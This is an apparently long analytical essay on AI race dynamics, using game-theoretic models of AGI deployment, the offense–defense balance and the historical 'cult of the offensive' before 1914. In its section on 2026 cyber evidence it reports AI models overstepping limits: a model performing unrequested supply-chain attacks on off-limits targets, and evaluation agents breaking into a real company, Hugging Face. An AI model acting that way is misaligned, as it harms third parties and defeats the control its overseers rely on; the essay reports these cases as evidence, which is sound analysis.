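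Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that he first posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, reaches a much grimmer result. David Tan, a finance scholar, considers two states that are both close to deploying AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. The system is safe with probability π, and then the leader gets its value, *V*. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. The leader also pays an investment cost, *I*. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

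- Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Leading is therefore better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*.

Suppose the system has an even chance of being safe, its value is 50, the catastrophe costs 100 and the investment costs 1. The leader expects to lose 26 and the follower expects to lose 50, so each state wants to lead. If the catastrophe costs 1,000, they expect to lose 476 and 500. Leading is still better by 24, so the worse catastrophe deters neither state. Tan uses the term *suicide region* for the range of system values at which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The region runs from 2 to 102 when the catastrophe costs 100, and from 2 to 1,002 when it costs 1,000.

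The prospect of catastrophe can even speed up the race. If each state believes that its own system would be safer than its rival's, it has an extra reason to go first, and a larger potential catastrophe strengthens that reason. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that refrains from striking can expect to survive, so the prospect of greater destruction makes a first strike less attractive.

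But if neither state deployed, each would get 0, which is better than losing 26 or 50. Tan leaves out this option when his states compare leading with following, because he assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will go ahead. In terms of the earlier example, he sets trust at zero. That may fairly describe two governments that each believe the other is weeks from success, but it can't show that they were bound to reach that point. Tan notes that in a RAND model of the choice *before* a race, cooperation is stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

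His remedies change the payoffs. A state could post collateral that it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, but he admits that full deterrence would take twice the cost of the catastrophe, which nobody could pay. Alternatively, the winner could promise to share its gains, though in the example above the loser would have to receive about 49.5% of them. A state would also need to believe that a winner with a decisive advantage would keep its promise, which is the commitment problem at its most severe.

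*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which the chance of catastrophe depends on what the states choose. Each state either pauses to maximize safety or races. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins, there is a 15% risk that its system escapes control. A pausing state can still win, and its win is always safe. A safe win is worth 1, losing to a safe winner can be worth as little as 0, and each state loses *C* if the winning system escapes control.

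Almost everything then depends on *C*. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

| Cost of losing control, relative to a safe win | Result |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both states race, whatever they expect of each other |
| 2 | Each pauses if it is at least 79% sure that the other will |
| 5 | Each pauses if it is at least 20% sure that the other will |
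| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other |

The same model can therefore produce a prisoner's dilemma, a trust dilemma or harmony. In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe makes no difference to the race because a state can't reduce the danger by waiting. Here, pausing does reduce the danger, so the prospect of a bad enough catastrophe gives a state a reason to stop.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly believe losing control would do great harm. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model is about the beliefs of the leaders who decide, but the evidence is mostly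 about scientists, voters and diplomatic statements, and a declaration of concern commits leaders to very little.

### Is China racing?

All three models require an estimate of what the rival will do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that Americans may be getting this estimate wrong. They see three dangers in racing: the United States could lose, it could provoke a war, or the winner could lose control of the technology. The first two are familiar from older arms races. They consider the third new and potentially far worse.

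They find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, judging by what it says and does in public. Neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that characterized the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They compare the lobbying, much of which comes from technology companies, with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China.

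Rendall and colleagues fear that the belief that China is racing could come true. If American leaders act on it, China may conclude that it has to race, and the Americans will then feel vindicated. This is Jervis's spiral, starting from a mistaken belief.

Their evidence is mainly about public conduct, which a government with a secret program would try to control. Some Chinese companies also talk about superintelligence openly. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards it, with more than $53 billion of investment. Still, one company's plans are weak evidence of what the Chinese state intends.

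NIPP (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, takes the opposite view. It argues that courts would more or less force Americans to comply with an AI agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that nobody in China complied. It cites Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control as precedents. It also argues that China is behind in AI models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain by speeding up while everyone else slowed down. In effect, NIPP assigns China a payoff of 5 for racing alone.

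The strongest precedent for this view is probably the Soviet Union's vast biological weapons program, which it ran secretly for years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, a treaty with no inspections. The model by Roussel and colleagues also gives some support to the argument about lagging. In that model, the leader pauses and the laggard races if the leader is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, and if losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

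Neither point shows that China would cheat on an agreement with good inspections. A state that is behind may want a pause for selfish reasons and still keep to it as long as the others do. But NIPP's argument makes it unsafe to assume, as Katzke and Futerman do, that each side cares only about security.

Rendall and colleagues recommend that states share what they learn about making AI safe, even with opponents, and this advice doesn't depend on settling the dispute. No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Separating safety knowledge from knowledge that makes AI more powerful may be harder, but where it is possible, sharing would lower the danger whoever won.

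### Telling defensive AI from offensive AI

In Jervis's terms, the security dilemma is worst when offense has the advantage and can't be distinguished from defense. That distinction may be hard to draw for AI, and it is already hard to draw in the computer networks AI runs on. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) argued that states break into one another's networks partly to defend themselves, because the best way to learn about a coming attack is often to watch the attacker prepare it. But a state that wants to attack a network also has to get inside it first. Officials who discover an intruder can't easily tell whether it came to watch or to prepare an attack, so they tend to assume the worst. AI that finds software flaws adds to the problem because its owner can use it to repair the flaws or to exploit them.

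Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe develop the point in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025). For any technology with both military and civilian uses, they ask whether others can tell those uses apart and how deeply the technology is built into a country's economy and armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look very closely. If the technology is everywhere, a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. AI has both problems, which puts it in what they call a "dead zone" for arms control. States can disguise military work as civilian, and inspections thorough enough to catch them would expose algorithms, training data and military weaknesses.

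Vaynman and Volpe don't expect a global treaty to solve this, and instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make military AI distinguishable by agreeing that it must carry verifiable watermarks, run on distinct hardware or follow particular safety protocols. States would gain from being able to see what rivals are doing. Companies would join, they argue, because members could charge governments more, keep access to valuable markets and get state help with the cost of complying. Historical precedents suggest that companies sometimes join restrictive groups for these reasons. But such markers are useful only if armed forces can't gain much by omitting them, and a state planning to cheat would have the strongest motive to omit them.

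Katzke and Futerman draw on earlier work by Vaynman and Volpe and accept that controlling AI in general is unlikely to work. They think superintelligence is an exception, because with current methods a project to build it would need the very largest data centers, which are visible to satellites, and because no economy depends on it until someone succeeds. But companies also use very large data centers to build ordinary commercial systems, and satellite images don't show what the chips inside are computing. An agreement could avoid this problem by limiting all of the largest projects, whatever their purpose, but this would mean giving up some civilian benefits. Katzke and Futerman also concede that control would become harder if developers learned to spread the work over many sites or to do it with much less computing power.

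In the same RAND collection, Karl Mueller considers how states might reassure each other in the meantime. He warns that rivals pay more attention to actions than to words, and tend to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions. Racing hard would make American reassurances less believable, but holding back might not change Chinese opinions much. He advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential to a nervous rival, and recommends talks between the United States and China on reducing AI risks.

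The two governments announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. By Kydd's standard, agreeing to talk reveals little about either side's intentions, because even a state determined to win gives up almost nothing by doing so. Opening the largest data centers to inspectors would reveal much more, but it would also expose secrets, and Vaynman and Volpe expect both governments to refuse that.

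## The offense–defense balance

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defense has the advantage. Political scientists disagree about what this advantage consists of, and some doubt that it has much to do with war.

### What counts as an advantage

George Quester argued in *Offense and Defense in the International System* (1977) that offense has the advantage when armies can easily take territory from those who hold it. Jervis kept the link to territory and added two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether a state with a given set of forces does better by striking first or by waiting.

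These standards can disagree about the same weapon, such as the long-range attack drones that Russia has launched at Ukraine. The drones can't occupy ground, so they do little by themselves to help an invader take territory. Crews can launch them from trucks that are hard to find, so neither side gains much by shooting first. But the drones strongly favor offense by the standard of cost. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars, while an American Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, so a defender who relies on Patriots may spend a hundred times as much as the attacker. Guns and cheaper interceptors narrow the gap.

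Jack Levy surveyed definitions of the offense–defense balance in a 1984 article and found that scholars switched between them without saying so and disagreed about whether technology had favored offense or defense in several past eras. He concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful in theoretical analysis.

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann 1998) is the best-known attempt to repair the concept. It defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $10 billion and an attacker would need $30 billion to win, the ratio is 3, and a higher ratio means a greater advantage for defense. The paper assumes that both sides use their forces as well as possible, to separate the balance from differences in skill. Under this definition,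 drones shift the balance toward offense only if they make taking territory cheaper.

In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) used a looser standard. He thought conquest was almost never easier than defense, so he called a period "offense dominant" if conquest was easier than usual. He also counted alliances as part of the balance, since a weak country with a strong ally that will certainly fight for it is hard to conquer, whatever weapons it has.

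### Why easy conquest might lead to war

Van Evera explains the danger of striking first with an example. Suppose a surprise attack would turn a state's 1-to-2 disadvantage in forces into a 2-to-1 advantage. The surprise achieves little if an attacker needs 3 to 1 to conquer its neighbor, but it decides the war if an attacker needs only 1.5 to 1. The same reasoning applies to slower changes. When a small shift in forces is enough to get a declining state conquered, that state has more to fear from decline, and the case for preventive war grows stronger.

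He lists ten such effects. When conquest is easy, even fairly moderate states see opportunities to expand, and frightened states want more territory because their present borders are hard to defend. States resist one another's gains more fiercely because a rival can use one conquest to achieve the next. They present others with faits accomplis instead of negotiating, and they keep more secrets. Arms control becomes harder because a small amount of cheating matters more and secrecy makes it harder to detect.

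Arms races also speed up when conquest is easy. Each state needs more forces to offset its rival's, and it can't count on having time to build them after war begins, so it keeps larger forces in peacetime. New offensive forces then make conquest easier still, which strengthens the other effects. Van Evera argues that a mistaken belief that conquest is easy produces the same results, since governments act on what they believe.

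James Fearon pointed out that easy conquest could also make war less likely, because a state that goes to war risks losing everything and so ought to be more careful. Van Evera found this logically sound but replied that very few policymakers in history have argued that way. His reply is good, though a government that stays out of a war through caution probably leaves fewer records than one that starts a war.

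Formal models also complicate the claim that more offensive advantage is always worse. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024, with R. Daniel Bressler and Allan Dafoe) extends a model of Fearon's in which states choose between arming, fighting and living with each other. States do worst when offensive advantage is at an intermediate level, and do better again as it becomes very large. This result describes a simplified world, and the paper develops it through three increasingly elaborate versions of the model, the first of which takes each state's arms as given. Still, it shows that logic alone can't establish that offensive advantage is dangerous, so the claim needs historical evidence.

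### Testing the theory on two centuries of European wars

Van Evera tested the theory on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States. For Europe, he scored the offense–defense balance in each period from military factors, such as weapons and doctrine, and diplomatic ones, such as whether Britain was willing to oppose an aggressor. He then scored what European elites believed the balance to be, and compared both scores with the amount of war among great powers.

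| Period | Whom conditions favored | Whom elites thought they favored | Great-power war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Aggressors | Aggressors | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Aggressors | High |
| 1919–45 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
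| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

Van Evera concludes that war correlates loosely with the real offense–defense balance and very closely with the perceived one. His scores for the two differ in only one period, 1890–1918, when elites wrongly thought that conquest was easy. His claim that beliefs matter more than reality therefore rests heavily on the origins of one war, the First World War.

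The entry for 1919–45 also includes an awkward case. In the late 1930s Hitler believed in the offensive, while Britain, France and the Soviet Union underestimated it. Their faith in defense made them less easily alarmed, but it also encouraged the buck-passing that Christensen and Snyder described. Van Evera doubts that a shared belief in offense would have been safer, because he thinks an earlier crisis, perhaps over the Rhineland or Czechoslovakia, would then have started the war.

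The scores are Van Evera's own estimates, and he made them knowing when the wars had happened. They also depend heavily on diplomacy. He scored military conditions in 1856–71 as mixed, but counted the period as favoring aggressors because other powers stood aside while Prussia defeated Denmark, Austria and France in turn. Including diplomacy is a reasonable way to explain those wars, but it means the table can't show how much a new weapon alone raises the risk of war.

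Van Evera's evidence from China has a related problem. He treats the fall in the number of independent states, from two hundred in the eighth century BCE to seven in the late fifth century and one by 221 BCE, as a measure of the growing power of offense. He then finds that war became more frequent and more brutal over the same period, as the theory predicts. But states disappeared because of wars, so his measure of the cause partly contains the effect. He has separate evidence that attack became easier, including mass infantry, conscription and better siege engines, but he still rates the test as weak because historians know too little about the period to rule out other explanations.

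The United States, protected by two oceans, fought other great powers three times in two hundred years. By Van Evera's count, Britain, France, Russia and Germany (including Prussia) averaged five such wars. He admits that American democracy, or the absence of great powers on US borders, might explain the difference equally well.

In a draft paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) looked at a longer period and found only mixed support for the theory.

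### Railways, tanks and the armies that used them

In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Keir Lieber (2000) tested expectations about technology against four innovations since 1850: railways, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank and nuclear weapons. The usual expectation is that mobility favors attackers and firepower favors defenders. Railways and tanks should then make war more likely, and machine guns should make it less likely.

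Railways show how hard it is to classify a technology as offensive or defensive. They let a state gather a huge army at the frontier quickly, which seems to favor the attacker. But a defender can also move reserves along its own undamaged lines, while an invader has to march beyond the end of its railways, often over track that the retreating army has wrecked. Van Evera lists railways, barbed wire and the machine gun among the things that strengthened defenders before 1914.

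Lieber concluded that technology can occasionally favor offense or defense, but that leaders' beliefs about the technological balance had little effect on the likelihood of war. His later book, which drew on new research into the First World War, similarly concluded that technology neither causes nor cures international conflict, and gave more weight to power politics.

Lieber and Van Evera measured different beliefs, although their findings seem to contradict each other. Lieber asked what leaders thought about technology, while Van Evera's score also covered what leaders thought other governments would do. German leaders may have cared less about the range of French artillery than about whether Britain would fight. If so, both findings could be right, and the theory would hold mainly as a theory about alliances.

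Lieber's finding also does not settle the railway example that Zwetsloot and Dafoe used. They argued that interlocking timetables made it risky to wait. This could be true even if railways helped defenders once fighting began, because a government that expected to defend itself by rail still had to get its army onto the trains in time.

Scholars had used the offense–defense balance to explain outcomes ranging from alliances to the First World War. In *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, Stephen Biddle (2001) objected to the way the theory treats weapons. He argues, at length in *Military Power* (2004), that battlefield results depend heavily on *force employment*, the way armies use what they have. Attackers who disperse, use cover and advance in small groups under supporting fire can survive modern weapons. Defenders can blunt such attacks by placing their troops in depth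 and holding many in reserve. Biddle argues that the same change in technology can have opposite effects depending on which methods an army has mastered.

Two of his cases fit the argument well because their outcomes were the opposite of what anyone judging by equipment would have expected. In March 1918, German infantry using new tactics broke through British lines and advanced about 40 miles, with very few tanks and against the machine guns and artillery that had stopped attackers for three years. In July 1944, the British attacked near Caen in Normandy with more than a thousand tanks and control of the air, but they lost hundreds of tanks and did not break through because the Germans had arranged their defenses many miles deep.

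Glaser and Kaufmann can answer that these were differences in skill, which they deliberately exclude from the balance. This saves the definition but makes it less useful, because real governments have to plan for armies, including their own, that don't fight as well as possible. If Biddle is right, it also makes little sense to speak of one balance for a whole era, because the advantage depends on who is fighting whom.

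The theory still has defenders. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, argues that competition among states is constant, but turns into military conflict only when attack looks like a workable way to advance political aims. Whether it does depends on the dominant military technology and the geography in which it is used. An army that could cross Poland in weeks can still be stopped by the English Channel, and the ability of water to stop armies is one of his cases. Blagden claims less for the theory than Van Evera did, and his version is easier to defend.

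### When both sides invest more

Writers on the offense–defense balance ask whether a technology favors attack or defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask how the answer changes as both sides invest more in a conflict. They use *contest success functions*, formulas that give the attacker's chance of success based on each side's investment. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through software flaws, growing investment by both sides favors offense when investment is low and defense when it is high. They call this *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

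When two tiny armies face each other across a long border, adding a few soldiers to each side helps the invader, who can gather them at one unguarded point. Once both armies are large enough for the defender to strongly defend the entire border, further growth on both sides helps the defender.

In the cyber version, suppose a program has 100 flaws that an attacker could use. The attacker and the defender search independently, and each finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The defender patches every flaw it finds, so a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it. The probability of this is *p* × (1 − *p*), and the expected number of useful flaws is therefore 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

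| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected flaws found by the attacker and left unpatched | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | About 1 | About 63% |
| 0.999 | About 0.1 | About 10% |

As both sides get better at searching, the attacker gains until each side finds half the flaws, and then loses ground. The balance can reverse even if neither side outspends the other. This is why Garfinkel and Dafoe think scaling matters for AI, which is often used to do more of something people already do. A tool that makes flaws easier to find raises *p*, the chance of finding any given flaw, for both sides.

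The last column is less favorable to the defender. An attacker often needs only one way in, and by that standard defense has no real advantage at 0.9, even though the expected number of flaws has fallen by almost two-thirds from its peak. The defender has to find almost every flaw. In practice it can limit the damage in other ways, such as by keeping an intruder in one part of a network out of the rest.

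The example also assumes that defenders patch every flaw they find. If they patch only half, the expected number of useful flaws becomes 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*/2). This keeps rising with *p*, from 9.5 when *p* is 0.1 to 37.5 when it is 0.5 and about 50 when it is 0.99. In this setup, the number starts to fall at high *p* only if defenders patch more than half of the flaws they find. Whether AI eventually helps defenders may therefore depend as much on how quickly people install updates as on how well the AI searches.

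Some of the other assumptions are too pessimistic about the defender. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which leaves fewer that only the attacker knows about. A defender who gets the better tool first can also find and patch flaws before the attacker starts looking.

### What the cyber evidence of 2026 measured

Anthropic tried to give defenders that head start. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. It withheld the model from the public but gave access to selected companies and software maintainers so that they could search their own code. Anthropic also said that more than 99% of the flaws had not yet been patched. That figure dates from soon after the discoveries, so it is a poor guide to how many flaws maintainers will eventually fix, but it suggests that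 finding flaws had become much faster than repairing them.

The announcement started an argument about how new this was. The security company AISLE reported that small, cheap models could recognize some of the same flaws when given the relevant piece of code. This suggests that attackers may not need the most advanced model for every step, but it doesn't show that the cheap models could have done Mythos Preview's work, because recognizing a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it in a whole program.

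The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Mythos Preview independently. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and was the first model to complete it. The network had no staff watching for intruders and responding to them, so the result shows what the model can do against a passive target.

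In September 2026, the news site The Next Web reported on the institute's tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a *supply-chain attack* (compromising software that the real targets depend on), even though nobody had asked for one and the targets were off limits. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. These percentages reflect both a model's ability to carry out the attack and its readiness to exceed its instructions.

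In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Because Hugging Face is a working company with real defenses, the incident is stronger evidence of offensive capability than any attack on a simulated network. But one successful break-in is little evidence of how often such attacks fail.

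These cases show attackers becoming more capable, but they do not measure the offense–defense balance. Jervis's standard is cost, so a measurement would also have to include what the same AI saves defenders. A fair test might give equal budgets to a team attacking a network and a team protecting it, then raise both budgets and see whether the attackers' success rate rises or falls. The result would probably vary by defender, since a large technology company can patch its own servers within hours, while a hospital may run equipment that its manufacturer stopped updating years ago.

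## Overrating attack: the cult of the offensive before 1914

Van Evera scored European elites as wrong about whether conditions favored attack in only one period, 1890–1918. He had first made that argument 14 years earlier in *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984), arguing that soldiers and governments believed attack had a large advantage when in fact defense did, and that this belief was a principal cause of the First World War. In the same issue of *International Security*, Jack Snyder's *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (Snyder, 1984) asked why general staffs had held the belief against the evidence.

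The Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had already shown how deadly it was to cross open ground towards an entrenched enemy armed with modern weapons. But the Japanese had attacked entrenched Russians and won, with terrible losses, and many European officers took this as proof that determined infantry could still succeed.

Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, offered a mathematical proof that better guns help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and every man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If every man fires ten times a minute, the margin grows to 10,000.

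Foch's arithmetic is right, but he counted bullets instead of hits. Suppose the attackers need ten minutes to cross open ground. One in 100 of the defenders' bullets hits an attacker, but only one in 2,000 of the attackers' bullets hits a man in a trench. If each man fires once a minute, the attackers lose about 100 men. If each man fires ten times a minute, the attackers lose nearly half their force, while the defenders lose fewer than 100.

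The German general Friedrich von Bernhardi conceded that defense was the stronger form of fighting, but insisted that attack was far superior in a war as a whole. A general could therefore understand machine guns and still belong to the cult of the offensive. Many Germans also expected weaker countries to side with a strong attacker. On 3 August 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, still hoped to reach an understanding with Belgium, which Germany was about to invade.

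### From the belief to the war

Van Evera argues that the belief that attack had the advantage contributed to the war by encouraging expansion, preemption, preventive war and secrecy. In the article, he looks for these effects in the documents of 1914. He later included them among the dangers of easy conquest in general.

Van Evera thinks that many Germans wanted a larger empire because they believed conquest would be easy both for Germany and for its enemies. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, wondered whether to plant trees on his estate near Berlin, because he expected the Russians to be there in a few years. During the July crisis, Bavaria's envoy in Berlin reported that the General Staff expected to defeat France within four weeks.

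The evidence for this step is the weakest. Some of Van Evera's quotations come from Allied wartime collections, such as *Conquest and Kultur*, which the US government printed in 1917, and their compilers had reason to choose the most alarming German statements. He also admits that German leaders sometimes used security as a pretext. In 1910 the senior diplomat Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter said privately that nobody would start a war unless Germany did. Van Evera replies that the public's belief in the danger allowed leaders to pursue expansion and sometimes pushed them into it. If so, the fear of attack is better evidence of German public opinion than of what the chancellor himself thought.

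**Preemption.** A government has reason to move first if it thinks a short head start could decide a war and one side could hide its preparations long enough to get one. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, told his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, feared Germany would mobilize in secret and seems to have thought Russia could do the same. The Russian army had reason to worry, because in 1912 it had failed to notice Austria-Hungary mobilizing on the Russian border.

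Governments usually detected one another's secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond within a day or two. Van Evera estimates that the largest possible head start was two to four days. Leaders said delays of about that length would matter, so their hope of gaining an advantage had some basis. But Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, thought Germany could safely start mobilizing two or three days after Russia because it would still finish sooner. Van Evera concludes only that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive".

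The German plan to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège is his clearest example. The army needed the railway bridges and tunnels there intact, so it had to surprise the Belgians. It therefore planned to send special units to attack as soon as Germany mobilized, long before the rest of the army was ready.

Van Evera uses "windows" for periods in which a state is temporarily strong or about to become vulnerable. In 1913–14 Russia adopted a program to enlarge its peacetime army by 40% in four years. On 18 July 1914 Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, wrote that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years and would then crush Germany with its numbers. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shirk a conflict if one arose. During the war Bethmann Hollweg admitted that it had been preventive "in a certain sense".

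These documents are strong evidence that German leaders feared decline, but weaker evidence that they feared it because they overrated attack. A government that trusted its defenses could still worry about a neighbor whose army was growing by 40%. Van Evera infers the connection, arguing that a larger Russian army would have seemed much less dangerous if Germans had known how well trenches would hold.

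The Russian, French and German governments tried to hide four of the five military steps that Van Evera considers the most important of the crisis. German planners concealed the attack on Liège even from Bethmann Hollweg. German diplomats never made clear to other governments that German mobilization meant immediate war, and British leaders spent some of the last days of peace on proposals that assumed armies could mobilize and then wait. Sir Edward Grey later wrote that he had thought Russian and French mobilization a reasonable precaution.

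Van Evera concludes that if Europe's leaders had understood the power of defense, the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would probably have been a minor disturbance that people soon forgot. He says this holds however aggressive Germany was, which historians still dispute. If Germany wanted to dominate Europe, the cult encouraged its ambition, and if it didn't, the cult explains the hurried mobilizations. But because his theory fits both accounts, it is hard to refute with evidence about German aims.

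### Why general staffs preferred attack

Snyder agrees that defensive technology should have made Europe very stable and that offensive war plans undid this. He explains those plans by the interests and habits of military organizations. An attacker chooses the time and place of battle, so staff officers can write a detailed plan and hope to keep to it, whereas a defender has to respond to someone else's plan. Attack also requires large, well-trained forces, which justifies bigger budgets and gives officers prestige. Soldiers also keep more control in a quick, decisive campaign than in a long defensive war, when politicians are more likely to interfere.

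In Snyder's account, these biases can produce offensive plans even when generals want only to defend their country. How much they do so depends on whether civilians keep the generals in check. In France, republican politicians distrusted the officer corps after the Dreyfus affair, in which the army had wrongly convicted a Jewish officer of treason. The politicians wanted shorter military service and more reliance on reservists. Officers thought reservists were fit mainly for defense, so they could use an offensive doctrine to argue for keeping a professional army. In Germany, civilians had little control over war planning. In Russia, some planners wanted to attack Germany and others Austria-Hungary, and the army tried to do both with too few troops for either.

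In his book *The Ideology of the Offensive*, Snyder concludes that military doctrine can make war more likely even when weapons do not, because doctrine may reflect an army's own needs more than the technology of the time. This explains how intelligent officers could ignore the evidence of recent wars.

Scott Sagan's "1914 Revisited" (1986) explained the offensive plans as a more rational choice, based on alliances. France and Russia each needed the other to attack, so that Germany would have to divide its army. Russia might have lost its only strong ally on the continent if it had stayed behind its defenses while Germany concentrated on France. On this view the offensive plans followed from political commitments that a purely defensive army could not have kept. The argument works well for Russia, which had promised to attack Germany quickly. It doesn't explain why France attacked in Alsace-Lorraine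 in August 1914, with such heavy losses, when it could have helped Russia by attacking later or more cautiously.

### Did the planners expect a short war?

Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, challenged the theory's factual basis, drawing on research historians had done since the archives of former East Germany opened. He argues that German leaders provoked a war to dominate Europe, knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. He denies that they relied on the Schlieffen Plan as a blueprint for quick victory, misjudged modern war, or attacked because they feared their enemies would move first.

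Moltke's own words suggest that he expected a long war. In 1905 he told the Kaiser that the next war would not end with one decisive battle, but would be a long, weary struggle with an entire people. In 1911 he decided not to invade the Netherlands, although his predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, had intended to. Moltke wanted a neutral neighbor through which Germany could import supplies, and he called the Netherlands Germany's windpipe. He would have had little need for this supply route if he had been certain of winning within weeks.

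But the same decision supports Van Evera's case about preemption. Because they would not cross Dutch territory, the German armies had to pass through a narrow gap around Liège and so had to take the fortress at once. Moltke's preparations for a long war therefore gave Germany a stronger reason to strike first.

Moltke's memorandum to Bethmann Hollweg at the end of July 1914 is just as ambiguous. He predicted a war that would ruin the civilization of almost all Europe for decades, but he still felt that he had to hurry, warning that Germany's military position was getting worse from day to day.

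Lieber's claim about the Schlieffen Plan depends on a separate dispute. In 1999 the military historian Terence Zuber began arguing that Schlieffen's 1905 memorandum was never the German war plan and was partly an argument for a larger army. Several other historians, including Terence Holmes and Annika Mombauer, disagreed. Whatever the memorandum's status, Germany invaded Belgium in August 1914 to attack France.

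Snyder replied to Lieber in the same journal in 2008, and Lieber answered him. Snyder defended *defensive realism*, the view that states mainly seek security and that expansion usually makes them less safe. Lieber argued that the new history favored *offensive realism*, the view that great powers try to dominate because dominance is the surest protection.

Evidence about how long planners expected the war to last can't settle this, because a general may expect a long war and still think that attack is the only way to avoid losing it. Evidence of how the General Staff judged its alternatives would be more useful. Until Moltke dropped it in 1913, the staff kept a plan to send most of the army east against Russia while a smaller force defended the border with France. Van Evera and Snyder are largely right if he dropped it because he thought the western defenses would collapse, while Lieber is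 largely right if he thought they would hold but that holding them would not make Germany master of Europe. The records that could show his reasons may no longer exist, since an air raid in April 1945 destroyed much of the German army's archive in Potsdam.

Germany went to war without stockpiles for a struggle of several years, and its artillery was running short of shells by the autumn of 1914. This suggests that the government hadn't acted on Moltke's warnings, though cost and rivalry between ministries could also explain the lack of stockpiles.

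Lieber has weakened the claim that German planners thought victory would be quick and easy. The evidence better supports a narrower version of the cult argument, in which leaders knew attacking was very dangerous but thought waiting was worse.

### False beliefs about a decisive lead in AI

The narrower version is also more relevant to AI, since few advocates of racing to superintelligence say that racing would be safe. They argue that coming second would be worse. That belief can do as much damage if it is false as if it is true. In the earlier example, two states that trusted each other could both hold back when racing alone was worth 3, but not when it was worth 5. If it is worth 3 but both governments believe it is worth 5, they will both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each.

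The RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues contains two versions of this concern. Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they expect AGI to do. If they fear that a rival will soon be able to disarm them, they may act even if that capability is a technical fantasy.

Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress could make the world safer. She thinks the greatest danger lies in the period before AGI, when governments are unsure of their rivals' capabilities, intentions and red lines. The longer this period lasts, the more chances governments have to miscalculate. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

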